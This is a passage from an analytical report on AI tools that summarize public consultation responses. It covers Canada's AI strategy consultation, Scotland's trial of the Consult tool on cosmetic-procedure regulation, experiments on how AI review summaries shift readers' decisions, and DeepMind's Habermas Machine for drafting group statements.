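The preprint's harshest accusation rests on a weak comparison of key phrases. A program extracted 30 phrases from each summary and about 2,270 from the submissions on each topic. Roughly 80% of the summaries' phrases also appeared in the submissions, but only 13% to 18% of the submissions' phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan called this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any accurate 100-word summary would produce it, because most of 2,270 phrases can't fit in 100 words. The cluster results are much better evidence of uneven coverage.

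### Did the strategy follow the summaries?

The government launched its strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026. The foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" and cites the more than 11,000 submissions to the consultation.

Parts of the strategy resemble the official summaries. The table compares what ISED reported hearing with measures described in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) and in two legal bulletins from Mondaq, *Canada’s AI For All Strategy* and *Canada’s National AI Strategy*.

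| What ISED reported hearing from the public | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Risk-based certification standards | A Canadian Trusted AI Certification program |
| Clear disclosures about AI use | Measures such as watermarks on AI-generated content |
| A national AI literacy strategy | A National AI Literacy Initiative |
| Independent audits and oversight | C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, including its evaluations of models |
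| Strict regulation, with penalties | New privacy and online safety laws, but probably no comprehensive AI law |
| A cautious approach | A target of raising business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 |

The first three rows match closely, the fourth matches partly, and the last two are in some tension. A target of 60% is compatible with caution if the safeguards are good, but someone worried about premature deployment would hardly have asked for it. Critics also found the safeguards hard to assess. Ha (2026) reported this problem on launch day in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) quoted Conservatives and independent experts who called the strategy "very short on details". The government later held a separate consultation on AI transparency,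 described in ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, so at least that part was still open.

The matches don't show that officials took these measures from the summaries, because they could have found the same ideas elsewhere. According to ISED, the Task Force reports also recommended AI literacy programs, trust labels and independent auditing. The public's full answers contained these ideas too, as did some of the questions, including one about how to improve AI literacy.

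The origin of the adoption target is even clearer, because the government was already asking how to accelerate the safe adoption of AI, scale Canadian companies and strengthen Canadian-controlled infrastructure when the consultation opened. It therefore seems to have chosen the strategy's direction before it received the submissions or the summaries, which could at most have influenced how it pursued that direction. Briefing notes and early drafts might show whether they did, especially if officials added or dropped a measure after receiving the summaries.

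No one can calculate the decision loss either, because the government never named a rule for turning the answers into a strategy and the respondents didn't choose from a fixed list of options. Anyone who claims that the strategy is what Canadians wanted, or that it ignored them, is relying on an unstated rule.

Whether better coverage of the worst-covered group would have been useful depends on what a planner was deciding. Going by the April figures, the cluster on distrust of technology and oversight contained at most about 480 of the 2,757 people who answered on trust, or 17%. A planner following the majority could have ignored them. But a planner designing a certification program to increase public trust would need to know why these people distrusted oversight, because a government-backed label may do nothing to reassure them. That planner would have learned from the official summary that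 sceptics wanted strict regulation.

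## Scotland's consultation on cosmetic procedures

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult, a tool built by the UK government, on a live consultation. The consultation asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as Botox injections and laser hair removal. Consult identifies themes and counts how many people raised each one. The official summaries of Canada's consultation didn't include such counts.

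The consultation ran from December 20, 2024 to February 14, 2025. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, it received 2,207 responses. Consult analysed only the answers to the six open questions. The other 17 questions were multiple choice, so on many issues the government also had answers it could count without AI.

### From written answers to counts

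Consult first reads all the answers to a question and proposes themes, which are short labels for points that several people make. Officials edit the list. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, officials review the assignments, and the tool counts how often each theme appears. *Consult*, a description of the tool by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also lists a step for judging whether an answer agrees with a proposal.

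The Scottish officials edited the themes over several rounds. They split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, and they kept some less common points because they considered them important. These edits make the counts more useful for the decision, but they also mean that the people running a consultation choose which opinions get their own count. An opinion that doesn't fit any theme can only go under "Other".

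### What an F1 score of 0.76 means

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's theme assignments with the officials' final versions. The researchers came from the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. Their main measure was F1, which falls when a model assigns wrong themes or misses right ones.

Suppose someone writes about a proposed licence. People assign the answer to cost, safety and training, while the model assigns it to cost, safety and access. Then

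precision = themes the model got right / themes the model assigned = 2/3,

recall = themes the model got right / themes people assigned = 2/3,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2/3.

If the model had assigned only cost and safety, its precision would have been 1, its recall 2/3 and its F1 0.8.

Consult's average F1 was 0.76, and the officials left 60% of its assignments unchanged. An unchanged assignment scores 1, so if both figures cover the same answers, the other 40% averaged about 0.4, which means Consult did badly on many of them.

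People also disagree about themes. In an earlier evaluation of Consult, the F1 between two reviewers was 0.81, and they chose exactly the same themes for 62% of answers. An F1 of 0.76 looks respectable next to 0.81, but the comparison is rough because the two scores come from different consultations.

### Reviewers who start from the model's answer

The Scottish reviewers saw the themes that Consult had assigned and changed any they disagreed with. Makinson and colleagues therefore measured how much of Consult's work the reviewers left unchanged, not how often people would have chosen the same themes independently.

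The two can differ because of *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Each answer to the consultation had one reviewer, who took a median of 23 seconds to read it and check it against a list of 10 to 18 themes, which left little time to resist anchoring.

The best evidence on the size of the anchoring effect comes from a similar tool, which the UK's Department for Transport developed with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.75 when people had assigned themes without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when they corrected the tool's answers. Anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions, and people wrote the themes for the first test while the tool proposed most of them for the second.

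Later evaluations of Consult make the stronger claim that it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability and health benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult's F1 score was 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers.

But all these reviewers were editing Consult's assignments, which could produce this result by itself. Suppose two reviewers each leave 80% of the assignments unchanged, choose independently which ones to edit, and never make the same edit. Each agrees with Consult 80% of the time, but they agree with each other only when neither has made a change, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Consult would have the higher agreement rate even if every edit corrected a real mistake.

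The two scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between, which could make a large difference. The Incubator for AI separately tested Consult on responses sent through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against people, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The jump might be due to clearer themes or to reviewers making fewer changes.

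The results from a consultation on the water industry are similar. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* makes the difference look much larger by reporting that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Agreeing with at least one of two groups is much easier than agreeing with a particular one. A tool that matched each group 60% of the time, independently, would match at least one 84% of the time.

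Evaluators could measure anchoring directly by having two equal groups of reviewers assign themes to the same answers, with only one group seeing Consult's assignments.

### Stable rankings and rare objections

If a planner acts on the most common themes, Consult's errors matter only when they change which themes those are. If Consult wrongly assigns 20 answers to cost and misses 20 others that belong there, its F1 falls but the count for cost is still correct. The stability of the ranking therefore matters more to this planner than F1.

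Makinson and colleagues found that the officials' corrections had a negligible effect on the rankings. They illustrated this with the question that had the fewest themes. The table shows five of that question's ten themes, which the evaluation identifies only by letter.

| Theme | Consult's count | Officials added | Officials removed | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
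| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |
| H | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| J | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The same three themes are the most common before and after the officials' corrections, but A was ahead of B by 41 in Consult's results and behind it by 79 in the corrected ones. This would make no difference to a planner who intends to address both, but one who can address only the most common theme would choose A from Consult's results and B from the corrected ones.

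This question was also the most stable of the six. Themes moved by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question, but in four of the six, one theme moved four or five places. Calling these shifts "negligible" is fair for a planner who reads the whole list, but not for one who acts on a single theme's rank.

A ranking can also stay the same when Consult misses many of the answers on a theme. Theme J is the least common in both counts, but Consult found only 5 of the 10 answers that the officials assigned to it. Consult doesn't miss this many answers on every rare theme, since it found 11 of 12 for theme H.

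If J were a decisive legal objection, its rank would not matter. Five answers might alert a planner who reads them, but not one who looks only at the top of the list. An objection that only one person raises may never become a theme.

The officials used the "Other" label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". Consult had therefore recorded roughly 200 or more answers as giving no reason when, according to the officials, they gave one that wasn't on the list.

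Officials caused some of these cases themselves, by using "Other" for general negativity or by overlooking an existing theme. When they revisited the answers, they often found that Consult's original long list had included a suitable theme that they had not kept. They advised other departments to trust the original themes more.

The later evaluation for the benefits consultation is even less informative about rare objections. When the Incubator for AI checked the rankings, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. For a question with 5,000 answers, that could exclude a theme raised by 249 people. Reviewers also marked over 3,000 answers (4.5%) as making a point outside the list, though the rate was almost the same for disabled people (4.41%) and others (4.39%). The Department for Transport tries to reduce the problem by having its tool look separately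 for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights".

Officials in Scotland read every answer, so they could notice an objection that Consult had missed. They did not have to estimate coverage from embeddings, as Mahajan did for Canada.

### What the Scottish Government decided

The main decision was how tightly to regulate each procedure. The original proposals had three groups:

- Group 1 procedures could take place in licensed premises, such as a beauty salon.
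- Group 2 procedures could take place only in a clinic regulated by Healthcare Improvement Scotland, with a healthcare professional supervising.
- Group 3 procedures also required a regulated clinic, and a healthcare professional had to carry them out.

About 2,100 people said where they would put each procedure. The table compares the Scottish Government's published figures with its revised proposals. The remaining respondents wanted no regulation or didn't know.

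| Procedure | Original group | Chose Group 1 | Chose Group 2 | Chose Group 3 | Revised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botox and similar injections | 2 | 18% | 15% | 62% | 2 |
| Radiofrequency | 2 | 23% | 30% | 33% | 1 |
| Cryolipolysis (fat freezing) | 2 | 19% | 27% | 44% | 1 |
| Hayfever injections | 3 | 13% | 12% | 68% | 2 |
| Electrocautery | 3 | 22% | 15% | 58% | 1 |
| Cryotherapy | 3 | 19% | 17% | 58% | 1 |

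Group 3 was the most common choice for each of the six procedures, but the government put none of them there and relaxed its proposals for five. Pairwise majority voting doesn't support the changes either. The groups run from least to most strict, so the middle respondent's choice should beat every other option in a two-way vote. That would put radiofrequency and cryolipolysis in Group 2 and the other four procedures in Group 3.

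Measured by first choices, moving electrocautery to Group 1 has a decision loss of 36 percentage points (58 − 22). But the government wanted the least restrictive rules that would still protect the public, not the option with the most first choices. It concluded that the original proposals sometimes went further than necessary.

Respondents' arguments seem to have influenced the government more than the number of people who held each view. Practitioners pointed out that electrocautery resembles electrolysis, which licensed premises can already offer. After reading comments like these, the government stopped grouping procedures by how risky and invasive they were, and instead asked which safeguard would best address each procedure's risks. For injections, it decided that people without a medical background could learn the technique, but that a healthcare professional should approve the treatment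 and stay on site in case of complications.

We can't tell how much Consult contributed to this. The open answers included the argument about electrocautery, but officials also heard it from practitioners, 71 of whom attended two government events. Professional Beauty's *Scottish health committee backs Non-Surgical Procedures Bill* likewise attributes the changes to feedback from the industry. The published analysis mostly describes how often themes came up with phrases such as "most mentioned" and "a small number", so readers can't compare Consult's counts with the decision. But the Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* links to the answers that respondents allowed the government to publish.

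The government followed some other majorities but overrode several. It proposed a minimum age of 18, which between 64% and 88% of respondents supported, depending on the group of procedures. But 57% opposed exempting practitioners in regulated clinics from needing their own licence for Group 1 procedures, and the government exempted them anyway because those clinics must already employ qualified staff. Although 53% wanted no local authority to license vehicles as premises, the government let local authorities decide because a ban could reduce access on islands and in rural areas.

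A bad AI summary can't explain these departures, since the votes came from multiple-choice questions and the government published the results alongside its reasons. Canada's strategy is much harder to assess because there were no comparable votes.

### The people who chose to respond

As in Canada, the responses came only from people who chose to take part. Of the respondents, 55% had no connection to the industry, 24% worked in regulated or medical settings, and 17% worked in unregulated ones such as beauty salons. People who worked in the industry were therefore heavily over-represented compared with the general public.

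For injections, an average of 75% of respondents from regulated settings chose Group 3, compared with 29% from unregulated settings and 65% from outside the industry. The overall percentages therefore depend on how many people from each group responded.

For the Group 2 procedures that don't involve injections, 47% of respondents from unregulated settings chose Group 1 and 13% chose Group 3. Among people outside the industry, 14% chose Group 1 and 46% chose Group 3. If about 1,200 more people from unregulated settings had responded and answered the same way as the others from those settings, Group 1 would have been the most common choice on average. An organized campaign could produce that shift without changing anyone's mind, though the government saw no sign of a campaign in this consultation.

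Theme counts need the same caution. The Department for Transport warns that how often a theme appears doesn't show how common an opinion is among the public, and that a more common theme doesn't necessarily have more influence on policy. Publishing results separately for each group, as the Scottish Government did for its main multiple-choice questions, lets readers see how much the overall result depends on who responded. Officials would have had to match themes to groups themselves, because the government didn't give Consult information about respondents' connections to the industry, to protect their privacy.

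### When officials stop reading every answer

The Scottish check was unusually thorough because this was a trial. In May 2025, the UK government said in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. It estimated the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year. In the water consultation, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for around £240.

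The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking everything, but said they would need more confidence in the tool first. By July 2026, the tool had a waiting list and there were plans to roll it out across government in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in which researchers and three New Zealand ministries used three language models to summarise and analyse consultations.

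Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* examined whether people would accept this use of AI. Nesta, a British research foundation, worked with the Incubator for AI and recruited 144 people to broadly reflect the UK population. The participants learned about Consult and discussed it in small groups in May and June 2025. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about the tool and 18% felt negative. Fewer, 42%, said its level of risk was acceptable to them, and 34% disagreed.

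When asked to pick up to three safeguards, 85% of participants included human oversight. Participants also thought officials should check more responses when a topic was sensitive or local. Nesta advises a new assessment if the government removes human approval of the themes. But approving themes is a weaker safeguard than reading every answer, because an official who sees only the list can't know what it leaves out. If officials can read only some of the answers, those marked "No reason given" are a good place to start, since they contained many of the reasons Consult missed in Scotland.

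## What readers decide after reading AI summaries of reviews

Most studies of AI summaries grade the text or ask people what they think of it. In DeliberationBank, for example, raters said whether they would approve of policymakers relying on a summary, but nobody had to make a decision using one. Product reviews make it easier to measure decisions, because researchers can show some people the reviews and others a summary, then compare what they would buy.

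### How summaries change a review

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models alter a text when they summarize it. On average, summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to its opening in 10.12%.

These averages combine long Amazon reviews with news interviews. The table gives the rates for 1,000 reviews. Its figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and from the researchers' replies to peer reviewers.

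| Model | Changed the sentiment | Favoured the opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 23.7% |

All six models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each review and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a change in sentiment whenever the two labels differed. In a test on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of summaries would appear to change the sentiment even if none did. The reported rate for three of the six models was roughly the same. The true share of false changes is probably lower, because if GPT-4o-mini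 mislabels a review, it may well mislabel the summary in the same way.

Most of the changes were towards neutral. For the first four models in the table, between two thirds and four fifths of the changes were from a positive or negative review to a neutral summary. Only about 4% of all summaries were positive when the review was neutral or negative. A shopper may not lose much from a muted summary, but a planner who wants the highest total rating needs to know how strongly people feel. Mahajan checked Canada's education summary and also found mostly softening.

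The results on openings are harder to interpret because many reviews open with a verdict, which a good summary should emphasize. Alessa and colleagues split each source into three equal parts and counted a summary as favouring the opening if its cosine similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. One peer reviewer also objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could not summarize text on the scale that models do. That is a fair answer for a shopping site, but governments already employ people to summarize consultations, so they need to know how the models' summaries compare with human ones.

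### Would you buy it?

According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, the 70 participants in the experiment on purchases sometimes read a neutral or negative original review and sometimes read a summary that had wrongly made such a review positive. They chose the product about 84% of the time after reading the summaries and 52% after reading the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

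Alessa and colleagues give a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the difference in choices, but no confidence interval. Working backwards from that statistic gives an interval of roughly 25 to 39 percentage points and implies more than 600 choices, or about nine per person. The test treats these choices as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. An effect of this size would probably still appear in an analysis that accounted for that similarity.

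According to the abstract, people were "32% more likely to purchase" after reading a summary. The 32 is a difference in percentage points (84 − 52), and it applies only to summaries with this error. If about 4% of summaries contain the error and each raises purchases by 32 points, the effect across all reviews is a little over one point. Summaries that turn positive reviews neutral are more common and might reduce purchases, but the experiment did not include them.

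The researchers told Live Science that the effect could be larger when more is at stake (*Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*). It could also be smaller, because people might check the source before an important decision.

Two larger differences limit how far the result applies to a consultation. First, a summary of one review can misrepresent only its author, but summarizing 5,000 responses also requires deciding how much weight to give each opinion. Second, a planner chooses for people who may disagree with each other and have to live with the policy, unlike a shopper, who chooses for one household and can usually return the product.

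### Summaries of many reviews

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of condensing many opinions. The researchers showed 278 people in the United States four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description. Half then read Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the others read the reviews first. After each step, all participants rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, both on five-point scales.

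The researchers rewrote the summary by hand to make it positive or negative. For example, they changed "easy to set up" to "hard to set up" and kept the rest of the sentence the same. The four reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so the summary sometimes agreed with them and sometimes conflicted with them.

According to the researchers' statistical model, a summary moved people's opinion of the product an average of 0.64 points in the summary's direction (95% confidence interval about 0.58 to 0.70) and their likelihood of buying it by 0.61 points (0.54 to 0.67). These estimates are for someone whose previous rating was average. The effect depended heavily on what the summary said and when people read it.

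| Summary | Shift in opinion | Shift in likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, before the reviews | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Negative, after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Positive, before the reviews | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Positive, after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Negative summaries may have had more effect because people had just read a seller's description. If the description had already given them a good opinion of the product, that opinion had more room to fall than to rise.

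Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When they conflicted with the summary, they moved opinions by about 0.7 points more than the summary did. This is reassuring for planners who read some of the responses as well as the summary, but much less so for those who read only the summary.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whatever they read first, but their test measures how much each source changed people's ratings, not the final ratings. Everyone had read both sources by the end, so comparing the final ratings of people who read the same texts in different orders would show whether the first impression lasted.

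People may also misjudge what influenced them. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. These rankings aren't necessarily mistaken, because someone who lowers their rating after reading a negative summary may not be convinced until they read four reviews that confirm it.

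Field experiments have found that AI summaries affect actual orders. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, tested them on the travel site Trip.com and found that summaries offering new insights were particularly effective at increasing hotel orders. More orders benefit the site but aren't evidence that guests chose better hotels.

Measuring that requires options of known quality. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom choose among five equally priced products: one superior, one inferior and three average. They were studying fake reviews, but the same design could show whether a summary leads people to the inferior product. Neither Alessa's experiment nor the one with Amazon's summaries had a correct answer.

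Summaries can also change the reviews that people write later. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Review Summary*, studied a natural experiment and found that people wrote fewer and shorter reviews after AI summaries appeared. The average rating of these reviews rose, partly because fewer people wrote strongly negative ones. If a consultation published a summary while still open and had the same effect, later responses would be misleadingly favourable, and even a perfect summary of all the responses would reflect that bias.

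### From products to policies

AI summaries can influence opinions about policy too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw search results on four publicly debated topics, with or without an AI summary. Seeing a summary shifted people's attitudes, intentions and policy support towards the view it presented. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on policy support.

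Those summaries described web pages, though, and the readers were forming their own opinions. A planner has to work out what other people think, which changes how we should judge one of the few remedies researchers have tested on readers.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, gave 144 people simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One described the discussion in words, and the other showed the percentage of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarized discussions look balanced, and people changed their opinions less after reading them.

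The pull towards the majority is a reason for people forming their own opinions to be wary of percentages. But percentages are likely to help a planner who is committed to following the majority, because a written summary can hide which side the majority is on by making a lopsided discussion look balanced. They may do harm if the planner must protect a minority or weigh arguments, because a large majority could make a good objection seem unimportant. The experiment can't settle whether percentages help or harm planners, since its participants were not choosing for a group. CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the study, also notes that GPT-4.5 wrote the discussions and that all the participants were in the United States.

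The percentages also have to be right. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), people's attitudes moved towards the level of public support shown in a chart, although the researchers had made some policies look much less popular than they were. A planner should therefore get tallies from code that counts votes or labelled responses, not from a model's estimate.

Other remedies try to improve the summary itself. Alessa and colleagues tested 18, including one that summarizes the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and then joins the results. Some remedies reduced the problem they targeted, but the researchers did not test whether any changed what readers decided. One method makes the model less likely to use words with negative sentiment. It may keep the summary of a neutral text from sounding negative, but in a consultation it could also remove people's objections.

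### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions that officials, legislators or committee members make from an AI summary with those they make from the raw responses. This is the most important gap in the evidence. We can measure what a summary leaves out, but without such an experiment we can only guess how often the omissions change a decision.

Researchers can run experiments on professionals doing their normal work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes one at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. A similar experiment could have officials decide the same case from different materials.

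In the missing experiment, researchers would first ask a group of people to rate a fixed list of options and explain their views in writing. They would withhold the ratings as an answer key and publish the aggregation rule, such as highest total rating, before anyone made a decision. They would then tell every planner the rule and randomly give each one all the written responses, a summary by a person, or an AI summary of the same length. All planners would have the same amount of time, and researchers would score their choices by decision loss under that rule.

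In a hypothetical case, 90 planners choose option A, B or C for the 100 people. Choosing A loses 340 points, B loses none and C loses 265. The numbers of planners below are invented.

| What the planners read | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the responses | 3 | 24 | 3 | 60.5 |
| Human summary | 6 | 21 | 3 | 94.5 |
| AI summary | 12 | 15 | 3 | 162.5 |

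Planners lose 34 points when they read a human summary instead of the responses, and another 68 when a model writes the summary. We need the human summaries to tell whether any summary would have done the same damage, and the group that read all the responses so that we don't blame summaries for mistakes planners make even without them.

The researchers would need many different cases. If one option is everybody's favourite, almost any summary will lead readers to choose it, so some cases should be close and some should have different winners under different rules. Others could include a single response showing that a popular option is illegal, with a rule that only lawful options can win. The researchers should also generate several AI summaries of each case and assign them at random, so the result doesn't depend on a hand-picked summary.

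Planners may distrust a summary just because a model wrote it. *When AI disclosure backfires* describes an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales site. The experiment varied the content of review summaries separately from their labels, which attributed them to AI, to a human editor or to nobody. A similar experiment with planners would separate the effect of the text from the effect of being told who wrote it.

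The experiment need not be very large. If planners chose the wrong option 10% of the time with all the responses and 20% of the time with an AI summary, about 200 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred officials making six decisions each would be enough for three groups, though the researchers would need somewhat more decisions because those made by the same person may be similar.

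A fourth group could read a random sample of responses for as long as the others spend reading a summary. A fifth could read the AI summary along with tallies calculated by code, which would test whether seeing the distribution of opinion helps people who have to decide for others.

Scotland's consultation on cosmetic procedures already provides some of the material. Respondents answered open questions and also chose how strictly to regulate each procedure. Researchers could give the written answers, or summaries of them, to officials who don't know the results, then check the officials' decisions against the multiple-choice answers. To determine the group's choice from those answers, researchers would need a rule that works without ratings, such as picking the option with the most first choices.

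## The Habermas Machine: group statements chosen by predicted votes

Planners usually receive an AI summary that the people it describes have never approved. The Habermas Machine, a system developed mainly at Google DeepMind, drafts many statements of a group's common ground, predicts how each member would rank them, and then has the members vote on the predicted winners. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

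### From opinions to a statement

Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
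4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. The group's members rank the four statements, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

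The Schulze method picks the draft that beats every other draft in pairwise comparisons, if there is one, and has a procedure for resolving cycles. The researchers chose it because near-identical drafts can't split the vote. If the draft with the most first choices won instead, 15 similar drafts of a popular position could divide their supporters and lose to a single draft of an unpopular one.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the predicted vote with most of the system's success in writing statements that people endorse. They also note that the voting rule is a separate component, so anyone can see which rule picked the text and replace it with another. Most AI summaries leave the rule unstated. But the rankings used in the predicted vote still come from a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

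### Results from 2024

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They used versions of Chinchilla, a model that is now very old.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they received training and could earn a large bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

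The critiques helped too. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have just liked whatever they saw last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the system could use the critiques for some revisions but not others. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the critiques.

The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue. A group of five that splits three to two has an agreement of 20 points, which rises to 60 if one person joins the larger side. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's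 opinions without mediation, and their agreement didn't change.

The study also tested whether the statements favoured the more popular side, which the DeliberationBank study had not done. Here, the minority was whoever started on the less common side of the issue. The researchers used embeddings to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement's position:

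statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position.

The minority made up 29% of the members on average. Its weight, w, was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale with the majority at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statements would be at 0.42 and the revised ones at 0.28. The minority's critiques seem to have moved the statements towards its position.

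These averages don't show that every minority received its proportional weight. The measure is also rough, because an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement that took no position would probably land near the middle and look like a compromise.

### Endorsement and fidelity

A statement has *endorsement* if the group's members agree with it, and *fidelity* if it accurately reports what they think. The Habermas Machine selects for endorsement, because its second model predicts how much each person will agree with each draft.

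When 155 outside raters judged the statements, they found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators'. But their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Vagueness can increase endorsement. Suppose three people want to lower the voting age and two don't. All five might endorse the statement "Young people deserve a say in their future, and any change to the voting age needs careful thought." A planner who read it would learn nothing about whether to lower the voting age. The machine's real statements may be much more specific, but endorsement ratings don't measure how specific they are.

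People can also approve a statement without agreeing with all of it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may do so because they see it as the result of a fair process, including one that ends in a "settled disagreement". In one survey, participants said their view hadn't changed in 60.3% of cases, yet in 66.6% they chose the group's statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least 26.9% of cases, participants said their view hadn't changed but still preferred the group's statement. The machine might have expressed their opinions better than they had, or its statement might have been broad enough to suit almost anyone.

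For a planner, the more useful data are the ratings participants gave to specific proposals before and after the discussions. The planner can turn those ratings into a decision with a stated aggregation rule, and can use the group's statement to help explain the decision or to find an option nobody had thought to include.

### Are 16 drafts enough?

A vote can only pick the best of the drafts on offer, and a model could write any number of others. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* how many drafts a system needs before we can say it has found common ground. Co-author Ariel Procaccia also helped introduce the concept of distortion.

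They first object that the Schulze method can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts, which everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51% of people slightly prefer the insulting draft, it wins.

Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Roughly, a group with a given share of the people can block that share of the possible statements. More exactly, a group can block a statement if

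share of people in the group + share of statements they all prefer to it > 1.

The core contains every statement that no group can block. In the example with the insult, any group of more than 1% of the people can block the insulting draft if all its members prefer the 99 neutral ones, because 0.99 plus anything over 0.01 exceeds 1.

The same test works on the 100 people choosing among A, B and C, where each option is a third of the alternatives:

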